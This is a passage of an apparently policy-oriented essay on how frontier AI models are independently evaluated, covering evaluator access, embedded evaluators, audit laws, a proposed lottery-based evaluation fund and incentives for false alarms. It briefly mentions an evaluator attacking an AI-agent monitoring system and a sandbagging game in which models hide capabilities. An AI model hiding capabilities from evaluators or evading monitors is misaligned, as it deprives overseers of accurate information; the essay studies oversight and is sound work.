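The pooled fund is still a proposal, and internal teams do most of the evaluations today. According to the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its member companies' internal teams assess both capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders join "where appropriate".

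Outsiders usually get less access than insiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the middle level, they see some of its internal activity and get substantial information about the model. At the highest, they can examine it fully and train it further. Outsiders can also be short of time. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

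Poor access can reduce detection as much as bias does. Suppose an impartial team with full access gets 90% of dangerous models to show their dangerous capability and recognizes the danger in 90% of those cases, so it detects 81% of dangerous models. A developer's own team has the same access but a stake in the result, and it manages only 70% at each stage, so it detects 49%. An impartial outside team with poor access also recognizes 90% of the dangers it sees, but it gets only half of the dangerous models to show their capability. It detects 45%, slightly fewer than the developer's team.

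### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Embedded evaluators are supposed to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

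In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators similar access. The heads of xAI and Microsoft voiced general support, which commits them to very little. Anthropic also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could apparently keep that pledge by using an evaluator it chose and paid itself.

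Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will test models, their alignment and their safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. No standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

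Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the company said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that it would pay Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

This is a fair description of the problem, but Anthropic could have done more without waiting for a law. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot dismiss a board member unless the trustees agree. The board still depends on Meta to refill the trust, so the arrangement only postpones the pressure, but six years is much longer than the time between AI model releases.

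Accenture also has ties to Anthropic beyond payment. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the firm helps other businesses adopt AI. A finding that restricted Claude could therefore disrupt Accenture's own work and its clients' projects. Accenture as a whole is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but Faculty may come to depend on it heavily.

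On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also said in the announcement that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's arrangement does not obviously meet this standard while Anthropic pays for the work.

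In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR cannot check Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from an audit of people they had lived with or dated.

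METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November despite its ties to the company, which partly answers this criticism. But Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. An evaluator can protect itself with a fixed-term contract that the developer cannot end early because of a finding.

### Disputes over publication

An evaluator can be free to publish its conclusions but not its reasons for them, as METR was after Anthropic's redactions in November. Anthropic cited a plausible safety concern for the redactions, but the secrecy also protects its commercial lead. Readers could see that METR and Anthropic disagreed, but could not judge which of them had read the evidence correctly.

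Charnock and colleagues suggest a rule for such cases. The developer sees the report before publication and has a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. METR did tell readers how important the missing evidence was. The rule leaves open who decides whether a disputed fact is sensitive or only embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues also want detailed public reports at least every three months.

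Their proposal has a more basic limit as a remedy for missed capabilities, because its minimum scope leaves out capability thresholds. At a minimum, they want embedded evaluators to examine how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. An embedded team could do all of this well while the developer's own staff still decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

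### What standards and laws require

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question (quoted in Charnock et al.). It also requires evaluators to step aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best of current practice and is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

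The levels mostly measure how deeply auditors can look and how much they must take on trust. A developer could therefore choose and pay an auditor who works at level 2. Brundage and his coauthors address auditors' independence through separate safeguards and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) go further in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, proposing that a separate fund administrator choose and pay the evaluator.

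| Standard, law or proposal | Status | Requirement on independence | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard, 2025 | No shares in the developer; enough access for the question | Whether to invite an evaluator, and which one |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge, 2026 | Work with independent outside auditors or evaluators | Choice, payment and terms |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal, January 2026 | Disclosure of financial ties; standard terms that prevent shopping for a lenient auditor; cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs | Payment, until someone develops an alternative |
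| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | No financial interest except a fee that cannot depend on the result | Choice of a competent auditor, and the fee |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; designation by 2028 | Evaluators must show independence, expertise and documented methods to earn a state designation | Whether to use a designated evaluator at all |
| Separate fund administrator | Proposal, November 2026 | Developers pay compulsory fees but cannot choose the evaluator | The right to object for a documented reason |

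DLA Piper (2026) notes that SB 315 is the only US law that requires outside audits of AI developers. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer must also keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, which could help investigators after an accident.

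The law does less about the conflict of interest. It bans payment that depends on the audit's results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer hires an auditor every year, so a strict auditor can still lose the next year's fee. The developer also publishes only a "high-level summary" of the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

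The audit may not check the capability finding itself. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and the internal controls that support compliance. A developer could pass if it promised a weak evaluation in its framework and then carried it out as promised. An annual audit also comes too late for many decisions, since a leading developer releases a model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

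Under SB 813, California will designate evaluators that meet the law's conditions, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Designation could keep out unqualified evaluators, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the qualified ones. The large credit rating agencies had government designations before the 2008 crisis, and banks still shopped among them for favorable ratings.

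Neither of the two federal proposals is law. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by organizations that the Department of Commerce licenses. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, has a similar system, but according to DLA Piper's summary, developers would hire the licensed organizations themselves. It would therefore preserve the most important conflict of interest, because evaluators would depend for business on the developers their findings could burden.

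### A fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and her coauthors divide the work among several bodies. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify and reviews their work. A separately governed fund administrator collects the fees and runs the assignments. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. An allocation committee rejects technically inadequate bids, then compares the rest on cost. If several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.

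The administrator pays when an evaluator finishes collecting data, delivers the evidence and submits the final assessment. It never needs to see the findings, and no evaluator earns more for a favorable result or for discovering more failures. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeat evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto them. If a developer withholds information, the evaluator can report that the evidence was insufficient instead of issuing a pass.

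Compulsory fees have working precedents. US public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their trials since 1992. But public companies still choose their own auditors, and drug companies still run their own trials. The proposal would go further by assigning the people who do the testing. That is closer to the experiment Duflo and her coauthors ran in Gujarat, where random assignment of auditors was part of a package that greatly reduced false reports.

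The proposal would compare bids on cost, which rewards evaluators who plan less elicitation unless the committee can tell how much is enough. Payment by milestone removes the reward for a convenient answer, but an evaluator who follows the plan with little effort gets the same fee as one who tries hard. Most of the necessary bodies do not exist, and compulsory fees need legislation. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organizations that evaluate AI would gain business from a compulsory fund. The proposed fund would also cover everyday harms in schools and workplaces, which could leave less money and expertise for catastrophic risks.

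### A worked arrangement

Suppose four developers each release three major models a year, and a law requires an outside evaluation of every model for hacking and biological weapons capabilities. Ten teams qualify to do the work.

| Step | Who does it | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a team by lottery | Fund administrator | Pleasing a developer to win the next invitation | Hoping for a job at a developer |
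| Fix the tasks, effort, retesting rules and scoring criteria | A standing panel for each type of threat, before testing starts | Choosing methods to suit the results | Lobbying of the panel by developers |
| Elicit the model's abilities | The assigned team, at the developer's office | Accepting poor access | Knowing that a positive finding could delay this model |
| Score the records | Separate scorers, who know neither the model nor the threshold | Wanting a particular model to pass or fail | Recognizing the new model from its skill |
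| Repeat a random fifth of the tasks | A second team, also drawn by lottery | Giving up early | Sharing the first team's blind spots |
| Compare the result with the threshold | A regulator | The developer's stake in its own case | Political pressure to allow the release |

The standing plan saves time, since a new round of bids for every model would take much of the two months between releases. The assigned team may try methods outside the plan, but it reports those results separately and cannot drop any required step. The same retesting rule applies to high and low scores. For example, if the rule is to keep adding tokens until the score stops rising, the team has to do this even when an early failure looks convincing.

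The scorers receive the records without names, mixed with records from older models and from models with a known hidden skill. They mark each record against the written criteria, and a statistician applies the formula in the plan. The administrator can test the blinding by asking scorers to pick out the records from the new model. If the blinding works and the records come in equal numbers from four models, about a quarter of their picks should be correct. If many more are correct, the scorers probably recognized the model, perhaps because no earlier one could have finished the task.

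Blind scoring fixes only part of the problem. The internal team in the earlier example had a 70% success rate at each stage, so it detected 49% of dangerous models. Replacing its scorers with impartial ones raises detection to 63%. The rest of the loss occurs during elicitation, where the people prompting the model almost inevitably know which one it is. If the lottery and the backchecks raised the success rate at that stage from 70% to 80%, detection would reach 72%.

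Spreading the backchecks across every evaluation makes better use of the same work. Suppose the first team gave up too early on five tasks out of 100, and a second team would have an 80% chance of succeeding at each. Repeating a random 20 tasks in every evaluation would catch at least one of the five about 59% of the time. Repeating all 100 tasks in one evaluation out of five would catch at least one only about 20% of the time. A single catch is weak evidence, because the second team may have been lucky, but a team whose scores others keep beating would stand out after several evaluations.

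The developer still supplies the model, so it could submit an earlier, weaker version or withhold a stronger one that it uses internally. Embedded evaluators are well placed to prevent this because they can confirm that the tested copy matches the one in use and see which models the staff rely on. The two arrangements therefore work better together, with embedded evaluators watching the company and assigned teams judging its models.

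Impartial evaluators may also hesitate to trigger a severe response, as the Old Bailey juries did. It helps to hide the threshold from the scorers, and to have the assigned team report what the model did and leave the verdict to the regulator. Without a law that gives the regulator this power, the developer would make the final comparison of the results with the threshold and could disregard an unwelcome finding.

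### Scarce experts, secrets and shares

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to invest at least $400 million a year between them. If each evaluation in the example cost $5 million, including the backchecks, all twelve would cost $60 million.

Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say that it overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and the evaluators they hire. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation as well as its independence. If only three teams qualify and one has a conflict of interest, a lottery between the other two is easy to predict, and a developer can build ties with both. Teams can pool their experts, and grants can help new teams start, but training specialists in biological weapons takes years. Until then, a lottery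 between two teams still keeps the developer from choosing its evaluator.

Developers also need a way to object to an evaluator with a real conflict of interest. But the field is small, and if each of the four developers could reject one team without giving a reason, all four might reject the strictest, leaving it with no work. Kalkar and her coauthors accept an objection only if the developer documents a conflict or a missing qualification.

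On balance, security favors embedding evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can protect sensitive systems better when evaluators work in its offices than when they connect remotely. But evaluators on site also see things by accident, and a lottery would send the same experts to rival companies in turn. Developers can vet evaluators, limit what they take away, and require a gap before they work for a competitor. Each precaution worsens the shortage of experts, and a developer could use any of them as an excuse to keep out a critic.

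Share ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to measure and ban. An evaluator with $1 million in a developer's shares would lose $30,000 if finding a dangerous capability cut the share price by 3%. Banning share ownership removes this loss but leaves the hope of a well-paid job at the developer, which may be worth much more. Cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a developer address that hope, although a strict one would discourage experts from becoming evaluators. The conflict is most direct for developers' internal evaluators, because AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares.

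### Evaluators who gain from finding danger

Full separation creates the opposite risk, that evaluators will declare dangers too readily. In the earlier formula, a developer declares a danger when its probability exceeds (K − A)/(sB + L). An assigned evaluator doesn't pay for safeguards or lose sales, so its K is zero. If it would suffer any blame for missing a danger, its cutoff is also zero, and its best strategy is to declare a danger whenever it sees any chance of one. In the bell-curve example, flagging every model costs society about 50% more than using the best cutoff.

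Some evaluators may gain from finding a dangerous capability as well. A dramatic warning brings publicity and may please donors who already worry about AI. An evaluator that also sold safeguards could create demand for them. Kalkar and her coauthors would therefore bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also cite a warning that evaluators and AI company staff share similar views about which dangers matter, which could bias findings even when no money is involved.

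A fund could correct for this by penalizing false alarms too. It could regularly slip in test models whose abilities it already knows, some dangerous and some harmless. If it penalizes a missed danger 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, an evaluator's best strategy is to report a danger when its probability exceeds 5%, society's cutoff in the example. Equal penalties would raise the cutoff to 50% and cause far more misses.

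The fund could also ask the evaluator for the probability that the model is dangerous and let the regulator decide what probability triggers the obligations. The penalty could then be the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. Under this rule, an evaluator minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes, whichever way it leans. For example, an evaluator who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.25 for saying either 10% or 50%.

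Both methods need enough test models to distinguish skill from luck, and those models must resemble real ones closely enough that evaluators treat them the same way. Evaluators can raise many false alarms even without a commercial stake. They did so in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, although being asked to find hidden capabilities probably made them more suspicious.

Over-detection is easier to expose when a finding rests on something the model did. If an evaluator reports that a model built a working exploit, the developer can run the exploit. A finding that a danger can't be ruled out is much harder to challenge, so the evaluator should have to say what further evidence would change the conclusion. It is somewhat reassuring that METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, even while criticizing the company's evidence.
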